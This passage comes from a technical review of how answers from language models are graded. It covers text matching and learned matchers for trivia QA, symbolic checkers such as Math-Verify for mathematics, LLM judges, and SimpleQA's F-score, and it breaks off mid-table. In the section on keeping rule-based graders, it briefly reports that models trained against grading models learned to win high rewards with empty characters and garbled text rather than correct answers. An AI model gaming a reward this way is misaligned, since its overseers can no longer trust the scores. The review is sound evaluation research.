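Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured the effect soon after such models appeared. They took 301 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark of real search queries, and collected answers from 12 systems. Two of the authors judged each answer without seeing which system had written it or what the reference was, and could use a search engine. A third person settled disagreements. These are the results for four of the systems:

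| System | Exact match | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| DPR (extracts answers from passages) | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| EMDR² (generates answers from passages) | 53.2% | 73.1% |

The two versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored lowest of the 12 systems by exact match, but the version given examples was the best by human judgement. The examples raised the model's exact-match score by 21 points and its human-judged accuracy by only 4, so they probably taught it mostly to answer briefly. On a leaderboard based on exact match, this would have looked like a large gain in knowledge.

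Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had missed. Half expressed a reference answer in different words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 21% answered questions with many possible answers. For instance, the reference list for a question about examples of government monopolies left out the US Postal Service. In 15%, the answer was more or less precise than the reference. Most of the remaining misses came from ambiguous questions or wrong references, which better matching can't fix.

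People disagree about how precise an answer must be. Kamalloo and colleagues accept both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the fiftieth star joined the US flag. Li and colleagues follow quiz competitions and reject "2021" when the question asks when Joe Biden became president and the reference is "Jan 20, 2021". A benchmark's designers have to choose a rule before anyone can call it an error to accept or reject a less precise answer.

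Some benchmarks write each reference as a *regular expression*, a pattern that can cover many spellings and word orders. Kamalloo and colleagues tested seven systems on 444 older questions with such patterns. The systems still scored about 10 points too low on average, but their ranking was nearly the same as under human grading. However, someone has to write a pattern for every question, and a pattern can't include an answer that its writer didn't think of.

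### Learned equivalence models

Another approach is to train a small model to predict whether people would accept one answer in place of another. Bulian and colleagues did this with *BEM* (BERT matching). They showed people a question, a passage, a reference answer and a second answer, and asked whether the second answer gave at least as much information as the reference without adding anything misleading. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on about 9,000 of these judgements.

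BEM reads the question along with both answers, since two answers can be equivalent for one question and not for another. "Secondary school" can stand for "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which teachers are retiring. The model's output is a number between 0 and 1, so BEM needs a cut-off just as token F1 does. Bulian and colleagues tried both 0.5 and a value chosen to give the highest accuracy on the training data. These are the results on new pairs of answers, which did not include exact matches:

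| Method | Accuracy at cut-off 0.5 | Accuracy at tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 76.0% | 82.9% |
| BEM | 89.7% | 89.8% |

The cut-off mattered a lot for token F1 and hardly at all for BEM, but that may not hold for other kinds of answers. BEM was trained on short phrases that systems had copied from passages, and Bulian and colleagues warn that it generally accepts extra details, such as a middle name or a more exact date, even when nothing supports them. On the NQ-Open answers, it reduced the 493 false rejections to 217, but it also accepted 18 of InstructGPT's incorrect answers that contained unsupported claims. Anyone using BEM on a new model should therefore check the cut-off on some hand-labelled answers from that model, and keep those answers out of the reported score.

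*PEDANTS* (Precise Answer Normalizations), Li and colleagues' grader, is simpler and follows rules from quiz competitions. It first predicts the question's type, such as "who" or "when", and which of seven rules applies. One rule allows well-known aliases, and another requires exact dates. A logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, then grades the answer using these predictions, the word overlap and the words themselves. Token F1 gives "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" the same score, 0.5, as "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021". PEDANTS can accept the first and reject the second because they answer different types of question.

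PEDANTS takes up 5 MB and graded 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor. In the same 2024 comparison, GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120. Because PEDANTS is so small, it can't recognize that "cold" and "chilly" mean nearly the same thing unless both words were in its training data. Li and colleagues found that larger neural models have the opposite problem. They often treated "king" and "queen", or "left" and "right", as equivalent, because words with related meanings have similar internal representations.

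### Nine graders on the same answers

In August 2026, Feng and colleagues compared eight existing graders with one of their own on EVOUNA, a dataset from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023). The dataset contains answers to NQ-Open and TriviaQA questions from five systems, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and New Bing. Each answer has a label for whether it agrees with the references.

Feng and colleagues drew 998 answers, about half marked correct and half marked incorrect, and ran every grader on all of them. They then chose 400 for human labelling, made up of all 167 answers on which their own grader disagreed with at least one of three LLM judges and 233 drawn at random from the remaining 831. Disputed answers are the most informative, but including so many would make the graders look worse than they are. To correct for this, they weighted each answer by one divided by its chance of selection,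 so a disputed answer counted once and a randomly drawn one counted about 3.6 times on average.

Two annotators labelled each answer separately. They saw only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts themselves. A third person resolved the 44 disagreements. 272 answers were correct, 112 were incorrect, and the other 16 were refusals or impossible to decide.

The study reports two error rates. *Strict error* is how far the grader's average score for correct answers falls below 1, and *lenient error* is its average score for incorrect answers. For a grader that gives only 0 or 1, these are the rates of false rejection and false acceptance. *Balanced error* is the mean of the two.

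| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% | 41.6% |
| Token F1 | 66.6% | 6.9% | 36.8% |
| Containment | 28.4% | 5.8% | 17.1% |
| BEM | 15.3% | 39.5% | 27.4% |
| PEDANTS | 16.4% | 31.8% | 24.1% |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 16.1% | 7.1% | 11.6% |
| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 16.9% | 6.2% | 11.6% |
| LLM judge, correct or incorrect | 19.8% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
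| FactForm (Feng and colleagues) | 8.2% | 7.3% | 7.7% |

Exact match rejected 82% of the correct answers, compared with 42% in the same authors' pilot on choosing confidence rules. The pilot's prompt asked for a concise answer with no explanation, while many EVOUNA answers are full sentences. The way EVOUNA was sampled also contributed. More than a fifth of the correct answers in this comparison were ones that EVOUNA marks incorrect, and an ordinary test of a good model would contain fewer of these. The strict errors in the table are therefore probably higher than they would be on such a test.

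BEM and PEDANTS did worse than plain containment on balanced error, which is surprising for models trained to judge equivalence. They did worse partly because the study used their raw scores without a cut-off, so a score of 0.4 for an incorrect answer adds to the lenient error even though a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected that answer. On AUROC, which needs no cut-off, they do slightly better than containment, at about 0.85 against 0.83, but that is a small improvement for the added complexity.

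### Correct answers that the references reject

Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA marks incorrect are factually correct, and about 4% of the answers it marks correct are factually wrong. EVOUNA's labels show whether an answer agrees with the references, while the new annotators checked whether it was true. The references still list Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio, so "Columbus" is marked wrong although Columbus is now larger. Another question asks where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from, and the references list the suburb of Moonee Ponds but not Melbourne, the city it belongs to.

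The 30% applies only to rejected answers, so its effect on a score can be small. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are marked correct against the references, and the same error rates hold. About 6 of the 20 rejected answers are actually correct, and 3 or 4 of the 80 accepted answers are wrong. The true accuracy is then 82% or 83%, close to the reported 80%, even though nine or ten of the labels are wrong.

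In a smaller audit, reported in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) checked the reference answers to 100 TriviaQA questions against online sources. Three references were wrong and five were incomplete. The model's answers to all three questions with wrong references had been marked incorrect. The 100 questions were not a simple random sample, so these counts don't give an error rate for TriviaQA as a whole.

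### A grader that looks up the facts

Feng and colleagues designed the grader *FactForm* to accept correct answers that are missing from the references. A language model writes search queries from the question alone, and a second call turns the retrieved Wikipedia passages into a short factual note. Neither step is given the answer being graded, so a wrong answer can't bias the search towards evidence that seems to support it.

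An LLM judge then reads the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form with fixed options. A program turns the form into a score:

- An answer that matches a reference gets 1, whatever the note contains.
- Without a match, the answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
- If the note doesn't settle the matter, a different answer from the references gets 0.75, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the judge believes it is correct, is unsure or believes it is incorrect. An answer that is only less precise gets 0.85, and one that is only partly complete gets 0.6.
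- A false statement about the very thing the question asks cuts the score to a quarter.

Refusals get 0 and answers that offer several candidates get 0.25. The final score is 90% this result and 10% the judge's own estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. "Columbus" gets full marks because the note supports it. But the note can also lead the judge to accept a wrong answer. FactForm accepted 9 as the Beaufort number of a gale, although the reference is 8, because its note loosely described gales as covering forces 8 and 9.

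FactForm had the lowest balanced error in the comparison, but its designers also ran the test. As a precaution, they fixed the grader and the analysis in advance and sealed all the scores before anyone labelled an answer. The result still depends on the setup, because human annotators who look up facts will tend to favour a grader that does the same over judges allowed to use only the references. When Feng and colleagues gave those judges FactForm's notes, the judges' balanced error fell from between 11% and 12% to just under 10%.

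All of FactForm's advantage came from answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the judge that chose between correct and incorrect had a lower balanced error than FactForm, 19% against 24%. With GPT-6.1 Terra instead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FactForm's balanced error was no lower than that of the ordinary judges on the answers they all scored. Looking up facts is well worth trying when references are old or incomplete, but the evidence doesn't yet show that FactForm is a better grader in general. It also costs about four times as much per answer as an ordinary LLM judge.

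### When text matching is enough

Text matching works well when someone can list every acceptable form of the answer, as with yes-or-no questions, months and chemical symbols. A language-model judge offers little benefit here and may introduce errors. Li and colleagues found that Prometheus 2, an open model built for grading, sometimes marked "No." as wrong when the reference was "No".

Text matching also works when the prompt requires a format, such as a single surname or a four-digit year, because the model then has fewer ways to write a correct answer. Evaluators can read a sample of the rejected responses to see how many failed only on format.

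For open trivia questions, matching is still useful as a first pass that accepts answers but never finally rejects them. Anything without a match goes on to a slower grader or a person. Such a pass needs a low rate of false acceptance, and it saves more work if it accepts many answers. The error rates and the share of correct answers in the EVOUNA comparison imply roughly the following:

| First pass | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong |
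|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 12% | 3% |
| Containment | 48% | 4% |

Containment would have halved the second grader's work and made acceptances only slightly less reliable. It is riskier with models that mention several candidates before giving a final answer, because any of those names can produce a match. For those models, exact match on an extracted final answer is safer.

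## Grading mathematical answers by symbolic equivalence

A mathematical answer can be written in too many ways to list, unlike the accepted names for a trivia answer. One half can be written as 1/2, 0.5, 2/4 or \frac{1}{2}. The last form is LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas that language models use for most of their mathematics. Graders therefore often test whether an answer is symbolically equivalent to the reference answer instead of matching text. They usually make fewer errors in the algebra than in finding and reading the answer.

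### From response to label

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* is a free grader that several popular evaluation tools use. It extracts an answer from the response, converts it into an expression in the Python computer algebra library SymPy, and compares that expression with the reference.

To extract the answer, Math-Verify tries a series of search patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches several times, Math-Verify tries the last match first and keeps the first match it can convert into an expression. The LaTeX patterns only find LaTeX inside formula markers such as dollar signs. Hugging Face recommends telling the model to put its final answer in \boxed{}, a LaTeX command that draws a box around a formula, and setting Math-Verify to give boxed answers top priority.

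The conversion removes many differences in form:

| Model's answer | After conversion |
|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10 |
| 10% | 0.1 |
| x = 1 | 1 |
| frac13 (broken LaTeX) | 1/3 |

Dropping units lets "10 cm" match a reference of 10, but it also lets "10 m" match when the question asks for centimetres. Equal quantities in different units still don't match, since "3 hours" and "180 minutes" become 3 and 180.

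Math-Verify then compares the two expressions, starting with the cheapest tests:

1. Compare the normalised texts.
2. Check whether the expressions have the same structure apart from the order of terms, like a + b and b + a.
3. If both are numbers, check whether they are equal within a set precision, so that 0.333333 matches 1/3.
4. Subtract one expression from the other and simplify. If the result is 0, they are equal.

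Suppose the reference is (x − 1)² and the model answers x² − 2x + 1. The two expressions differ in text and structure, and neither is a number, but subtracting the answer from the reference simplifies to 0, so the answer gets a 1. If the model had answered x² + 2x + 1, the result would be −4x and the answer would get a 0.

Math-Verify has separate rules for other kinds of answer. It compares finite sets element by element, matrices entry by entry and intervals by their endpoints. It treats a < 2 and 2 > a as the same inequality, and {1,3} ∪ {2,4} as equal to {1,2,3,4}.

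### Asymmetries and settings

Math-Verify can give a different result if the reference and the answer are swapped. If the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, it accepts the interval (1,2), but if the reference is the interval, it rejects the inequality. This rule is deliberate, because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise get credit for copying it from the question. The rule also rejects correct solutions written as inequalities, such as 1 < x < 2 for x² − 3x + 2 < 0, so evaluators can switch it off.

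The other asymmetry concerns chains of equations. If the reference is 101, Math-Verify accepts a chain that ends in "= 101", but if the reference is the whole chain, it rejects 101 alone. It is designed for references that the benchmark's makers have already put in the form they want. An evaluator who passes the reference and the model's answer in the wrong order will therefore get some wrong labels without any error message.

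The right settings also depend on what the labels are for. When developers use the labels to reward a model in training, Hugging Face recommends turning off the repair of broken LaTeX so that the model learns to write LaTeX properly. An answer such as "frac13" can therefore be marked correct on a benchmark but incorrect in training.

Verdicts can also change between versions of a grader. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, version 0.4.1 fixed a bug in how the grader read responses that boxed 1 and then corrected it to a boxed 2, which earlier code had combined as "1,2". PyPI's *recent updates for math-verify* (2026) lists version 0.9.0, from January 2026. A score is hard to reproduce without knowing the grader's version and settings.

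### Choosing a tolerance

Graders need some tolerance for numbers because models round their decimals. A common choice is a relative tolerance t, which allows an error in proportion to the reference:

|answer − reference| ≤ t × |reference|

With a relative tolerance t of 0.0001, an answer can be off by 0.01 when the reference is 100 and by 1 when it is 10,000. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four graders on wrong answers that were off by one. A grader with this tolerance rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. The other three graders, including two configurations of Math-Verify, rejected all the wrong answers.

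Counting problems often have large whole numbers as answers, and a typical mistake is to be off by one. It's safer to require an exact match when the reference is a whole number and use the tolerance only for decimals.

### Why no checker can be complete

Two expressions are equal if their difference is zero for every value of the variables. In 1968, Daniel Richardson proved that every program for checking this gives a wrong answer, or never gives one, for some formulas. His theorem covers formulas built from x, rational numbers, π, ln 2, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions by adding, multiplying and nesting.

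A grader needs a time limit, and if it records a 0 when it reaches that limit, it will falsely reject some correct answers written in an awkward form. No computer can settle all of these cases, though a faster one would settle more of them.

The theorem is about the worst case, and most benchmark answers are much simpler. For polynomials, multiplying out both expressions always shows whether they are equal. SymPy's tutorial mentions the theoretical limit but says that simplification works quite well for most common expressions.

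When a symbolic checker fails to match two equivalent answers, the cause is often parsing rather than algebra. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a case where SymPy didn't match two versions of the same probability density. One had 1/(1 + v²) where the other had 1/(v² + 1), and the paper attributes the failure to differences like this. But SymPy handles reordered terms correctly. Both answers also included conditions in words or symbols, such as "for u > 0", and it seems more likely that the parser failed on these.

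### Testing equality at random points

A grader can also substitute numbers for the variables and compare the results. At x = 3, (x − 1)² and x² − 2x + 1 both equal 4, but x² − 1 equals 8. A clear difference at one point proves that two expressions are unequal, so the grader can reject x² − 1. Agreement at many random points makes it very likely that two expressions are equal but doesn't prove it.

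SymPy has a method that checks equivalence numerically, and its tutorial uses it to match cos²x − sin²x with cos 2x. The grader doesn't have to find the identity that turns one expression into the other. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that discover equations from data, compared symbolic and numerical checks on a set of physics formulas. Both were right every time, but the symbolic check took 2.55 seconds on average and the numerical one took 0.03.

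Symbolic and numerical checks tend to err in opposite directions. *ERBench* notes that the symbolic check can miss equal expressions but doesn't accept unequal ones, so its score is a lower bound. The numerical check can accept unequal expressions, so its score is an upper bound, provided that rounding errors don't make equal expressions look different. Running both shows how much the choice of check could change the score.

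The values a grader substitutes must satisfy the question's assumptions. For example, √(A²) equals A when A is positive, but not when A is −1. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025) tell models to assume that all symbols are real and positive in some questions of *ASyMOB*, a benchmark of 35,368 symbolic problems. A grader that tried negative values could reject correct answers to these questions.

Some expressions have no value at the chosen points or take too long to compute. The checker in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), which looks for errors while a model is still reasoning, reports these cases separately from expressions whose values differ. A benchmark grader could do the same and send undecided answers to another grader instead of giving them a 0.

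### How much punctuation matters

Xin's main test used correct answers. It started from 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that don't change the mathematics, such as adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. Every rejection of a rewritten answer is then a mistake, and nobody has to check it by hand. These are the results for the four graders:

| Grader | Accepted | No verdict |
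|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 0% |
| Text, then numbers, then SymPy | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 0% |

The grader in the second row was right whenever it returned a verdict. All its failures were crashes, timeouts or answers it couldn't parse. Math-Verify always returned a verdict but was often wrong, and its two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs they were compared on. With LaTeX extraction, 93% of its errors came from spaces and punctuation. For example, it could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

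This result doesn't show that the text normaliser is the best grader for real responses. About half of the rewrites changed only spaces and punctuation, which the normaliser is designed to remove, and Xin scored each grader only on the forms it claims to handle. Models also produce these variants in different proportions from the test. The test is still useful for finding bugs, and any evaluator can run a small version by rewriting a benchmark's reference answers.

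### Three scores for the same responses

On real responses, text comparison can do much worse than Math-Verify. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) graded responses from two Qwen3 models in three ways. The models gave eight answers to each problem from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME, a US mathematics contest.

| Model and benchmark | "Answer:" line, text comparison | Boxed answers also allowed, text comparison | Math-Verify |
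|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 65.42% | 66.67% |

The prompt required a last line starting with "Answer:", and the strictest grader extracted answers only from that line. But Qwen3 was trained to box its answers and often omitted the line. Extracting boxed answers as well raised the 8B model's MATH-500 score by 59.6 points. The method of comparing answers did not change, so the whole gain came from extraction.

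Switching from text comparison to Math-Verify added another 18.2 points. Text comparison had rejected 2√2 when the reference was √8, and 0.5 when it was 1/2. It had also rejected one half because the model put it in brackets.

The study attributes these 18.2 points to symbolic comparison, but Math-Verify also extracts answers differently. On AIME, the same switch added 1 to 3 points, even though answers there are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and symbolic comparison should make little difference. Most of the gain on MATH-500 therefore probably came from better comparison, with a small part from extraction.

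### When training changes the format

The same study then graded a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned to reason more briefly. The model's responses to MATH-500 were less than half as long as before. It also wrote simpler LaTeX and more often gave its answer on an "Answer:" line without a box.

| Grader | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line, text comparison | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.42 |
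| Boxed answers also allowed | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.55 |
| Math-Verify | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.35 |

Depending on the grader, the training appears to produce a large improvement, a modest one or a small decline. Each row of the table uses the same grader before and after training, so keeping the grader fixed isn't enough to prevent this. The grader also has to handle both formats equally well.

When an answer had no box or other formula markers, Math-Verify could read numbers and simple arithmetic but not names, single letters or sets. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* added a second pass that puts the text after "Answer:" into a box and runs Math-Verify again. This raised the trained model's score to about 96.2%. The original model gained at most 0.73 points, which would put it between 96.4% and 97.1%, so training had hardly changed the model's mathematical accuracy.

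### Re-grading the Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard had the same problems a year earlier. Its second version included MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult competition problems. The grader for MATH-Hard expected each response to end with a fixed sentence beginning "Final answer is", but many models put the answer in a box or used a sentence of their own.

In February 2025, Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reported new grades for all 3,751 models submitted to the leaderboard. Each of the three steps had caused errors:

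| Step | Example | Old grader |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Concluding he has" followed by a boxed 5 | Found no answer |
| Parsing | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Read it as 0 |
| Comparison | k = 1, with a reference of 1 | Rejected it |

Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, or 61 more problems solved per model. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled because DeepSeek models usually box their answers. Some models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra problems. The top four places on the overall leaderboard stayed the same, but many models moved by 200 places or more.

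Hugging Face also compares Math-Verify with two other graders by the score each one gives, which is 13.3% for Math-Verify and 12.9% and 8.0% for the others. Higher scores don't prove that a grader is more accurate, since a grader that accepted every answer would give the highest scores. The examples show that the old grader was too strict, but only a comparison with known labels can show whether the new one is too lenient.

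### How many correct answers rules reject

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o label them. On 1,000 of the responses, its labels agreed closely with human labels (kappa = 0.93). They then tested Math-Verify and two other rule-based graders on the responses of one strong model.

All three graders had a *precision* above 99%, which means that over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. Their average *recall*, or sensitivity, was only 86%, so they rejected about one correct answer in seven. On the harder problems of Skywork-OR1, recall fell to 78%. Because these graders almost never accepted wrong answers, the higher scores on the leaderboard were probably mostly deserved.

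Recall was also lower for stronger models. Math-Verify accepted an average of 92% of the correct answers from two models that reason at length, and a larger share of those from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the questions that only strong models can solve, because the answers to those questions tend to be more complicated.

This understates the lead of strong models. Suppose a weak model gets 50% of questions right and the grader accepts 98% of its correct answers, while a strong model gets 90% right and the grader accepts 92% of those. If the grader accepts no wrong answers, the models score 49% and about 83%, so the measured gap is about 34 points instead of 40.

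In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of the answers that one rule-based grader had rejected were correct. Like the 30% for EVOUNA, this is a share of the rejected answers, not of all the correct ones. They counted a rejected answer as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

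### Sending rejected answers to a language model

Rule-based graders can serve as a first pass, as text matching can for trivia. When Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck the answers that the rules rejected, recall rose by about 3 points and precision stayed above 98%.

The rejected answers are hard to grade, and small models make many mistakes on them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B accepted 59% of the correct answers among them, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct. Using a small model to grade every answer could be worse than combining it with rules, because it sometimes overthought easy cases.

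Newer evaluations use stronger models to judge answers that the symbolic check fails to match. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), the models being tested must answer in a form SymPy can read, which avoids parsing LaTeX. SymPy checks each answer first, and if it finds no match, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash vote on whether the answer is correct.

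Other researchers prefer LLM judges to rules. Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, describe failures of symbolic comparison in two popular evaluation tools and propose an LLM judge instead. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* uses OpenAI's o3 to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Whether this improves on rules depends heavily on the judge.

### Two judges on Olympiad problems

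Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, compared two LLM judges on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems. The judges were Omni-Judge, a small model that the benchmark's makers had trained to grade answers, and GPT-5 mini. A mathematician first reviewed every problem, edited 647 and marked 247 as unsuitable for comparison with a single reference answer. Both judges then graded five strong models' answers to the remaining 4,181 problems.

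Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with GPT-5 mini as judge but not with Omni-Judge. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored Kimi K2 Thinking about 4 points higher. Adding a constant to every model's score wouldn't correct errors like these.

To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Fourteen had a faulty question or reference answer. Among the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. In one case it rejected an answer that differed from the reference only in how far a fraction had been simplified, although a computer algebra system would have shown immediately that the two were equal.

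In a harder case, the reference was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and the model's answer was n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. Both give 4 when n is 3 and 7 when n is 4, and the mathematicians confirmed that they are always equal. GPT-5 mini accepted the answer, but Omni-Judge rejected it. Simplifying the difference between the two expressions might not have shown that they are equal, but trying values of n would have suggested it.

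The 96.4% covers only the answers on which the judges disagreed, which were a minority, so it isn't Omni-Judge's overall error rate. The audit also misses answers that both judges got wrong. But it shows that a judge can be too weak for a benchmark even when the models still have room to improve.

### Wrong references and unsuitable questions

In 11 of the 14 faulty cases from the audit, the reference answer was wrong or incomplete. One question asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference listed four pairs, the largest being (3,1) and (1,3), but (9,2) also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers all the pairs. GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because it was instructed to trust the reference. Omni-Judge marked it correct, but for the wrong reasons.

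Ballon and colleagues found these errors only because the judges disagreed. They did not check every reference answer, so the remaining 4,181 problems probably contain more errors.

Some of the 247 problems set aside were missing an image. GPT-5 correctly responded that it lacked the information to solve 28 of them, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Other problems asked for an estimate and had their own scoring rule. One of GPT-5's estimates would have earned 18.44 of 20 points in the contest but got a 0 on the benchmark. Someone probably has to read the questions to notice that they don't suit the grader.

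### Reasons to keep rules

GPT-5 mini's results are good evidence for using capable LLM judges, but rules have advantages that accuracy doesn't measure. Like text matching, rules take little compute and give repeatable labels, unless a comparison reaches its time limit. An evaluator can also trace any verdict to the rule that produced it.

Rule-based graders are also harder to fool than grading models. When Huang and colleagues used grading models to reward another model in training, that model sometimes learned to get high rewards by writing certain patterns instead of correct answers. Empty characters and garbled text fooled every grading model that wrote out its reasoning, while models that gave a verdict directly were more resistant. Some models trained specifically for grading were more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to exploit when used to reward another model.

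This risk is smaller on a benchmark, because the model being tested usually hasn't trained against that judge. For whole-number answers, rule-based grading with careful answer extraction is normally enough. Expressions, sets and answers containing words are better graded in two passes, first by rules and then by a strong judge.

### Proofs

Comparing final answers doesn't work when a question asks for a proof. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can check whether a proof written in its notation is valid. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that the only thing left to judge is whether the formal statement matches the question's intended meaning. Small details can change the meaning. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation of a statement about differences may be true when the original is false, or much easier to prove. Miranda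 considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof. No formal check can detect the mismatch, because the intended meaning exists only in ordinary language. A person or an LLM judge still has to compare the two statements, but that is usually far less work than checking a long proof line by line.

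## Grading short factual answers with an LLM judge

Newer benchmarks of short factual answers generally use an LLM judge, which can accept many correct answers that text matching rejects because of their wording. The judge compares the response with the reference answer and decides whether they mean the same thing, without looking anything up.

### What the judge sees

Many later benchmarks follow the pattern of SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had annotators write questions with a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. The annotators could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, for example, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right, so they had to ask for the city or the company. Answers to such questions are much easier for an LLM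 judge to grade.

The judge gets one prompt containing the question, the reference answer and the response. Most of the prompt, which runs to more than 900 words, consists of rules and worked examples. The judge replies with a single letter that stands for one of three labels:

- *Correct* means that the response fully contains the reference answer and nothing in it contradicts that answer.
- *Incorrect* means that something in the response contradicts the reference answer, even if the response hedges.
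- *Not attempted* means that the response doesn't fully give the reference answer but doesn't contradict it either.

One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The rules give these labels:

| Response | Label |
|---|---|
| Wout Weghorst | Correct |
| I think it was Wout Weghorst, but I'd have to check. | Correct |
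| Wout Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk | Incorrect |
| It was either Wout Weghorst or Virgil van Dijk. | Incorrect |
| I don't know. | Not attempted |

Exact match would accept only the first response, and containment would accept the first four. The doubt in the second response doesn't affect its label, which depends on the answer given. Admitting ignorance does matter when an answer is incomplete. If the question asks for the names of Obama's two daughters, "Malia" alone is labeled incorrect, but a response that gives Malia and admits to not knowing the other name is labeled not attempted.

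The judge also accepts misspelled names if the person is clearly the same, and answers that leave out details the question already implies. Numbers must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is 120k, 115k and 124k are correct, 113k is incorrect, and "around 100k" counts as "not attempted". One of the prompt's examples breaks this rule. It marks a height of 1.75 as correct when the reference is 1.73 m, to show that the response may omit the unit. Two judges could reasonably disagree on a similar case if one followed the rule and the other followed the example.

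### The F-score and when guessing pays

Suppose a model attempts a of n questions and gets c of them correct. Wei and colleagues report the share correct overall, c/n, and the share correct among attempted questions, c/a. The *F-score* is the harmonic mean of the two:

F = 2 / (n/c + a/c) = 2c / (n + a)

Models with very different habits can get the same F-score. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark with 1,000 questions, report an example:

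| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 |

Gemini gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Claude, which declined most questions.

The F-score also rewards a lot of guessing. Suppose a model guesses on a question it would otherwise have left unanswered, and the guess has a chance p of being right. The number of attempted questions rises by 1 and the expected number of correct answers rises by p, so the expected F-score becomes 2(c + p) / (n + a + 1). This is higher than before if

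(c + p)(n + a) > c(n + a + 1)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves p(n + a) > c, so the guess pays whenever

p > c / (n + a) = F/2

Guessing raises a model's expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half its current F-score. Wei and colleagues warn that guessing always helps when that chance is above 50%, but this is the highest the threshold can be, since the F-score cannot exceed 100. For most models it is much lower. Claude Opus 4, with an F-score of 28.3, would gain by guessing whenever it had more than a 14% chance of being right. If it answered every question it had declined and got 20% of them right, its F-score would rise from 28.3 to 32.1, while its wrong answers would increase from 16 to 68 per 100 questions.

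A fixed penalty for wrong answers avoids this. A correct answer earns 1 point, an unanswered question earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. A guess with probability p of being correct then earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is positive if p is greater than k/(1 + k).

| Score | Guess if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
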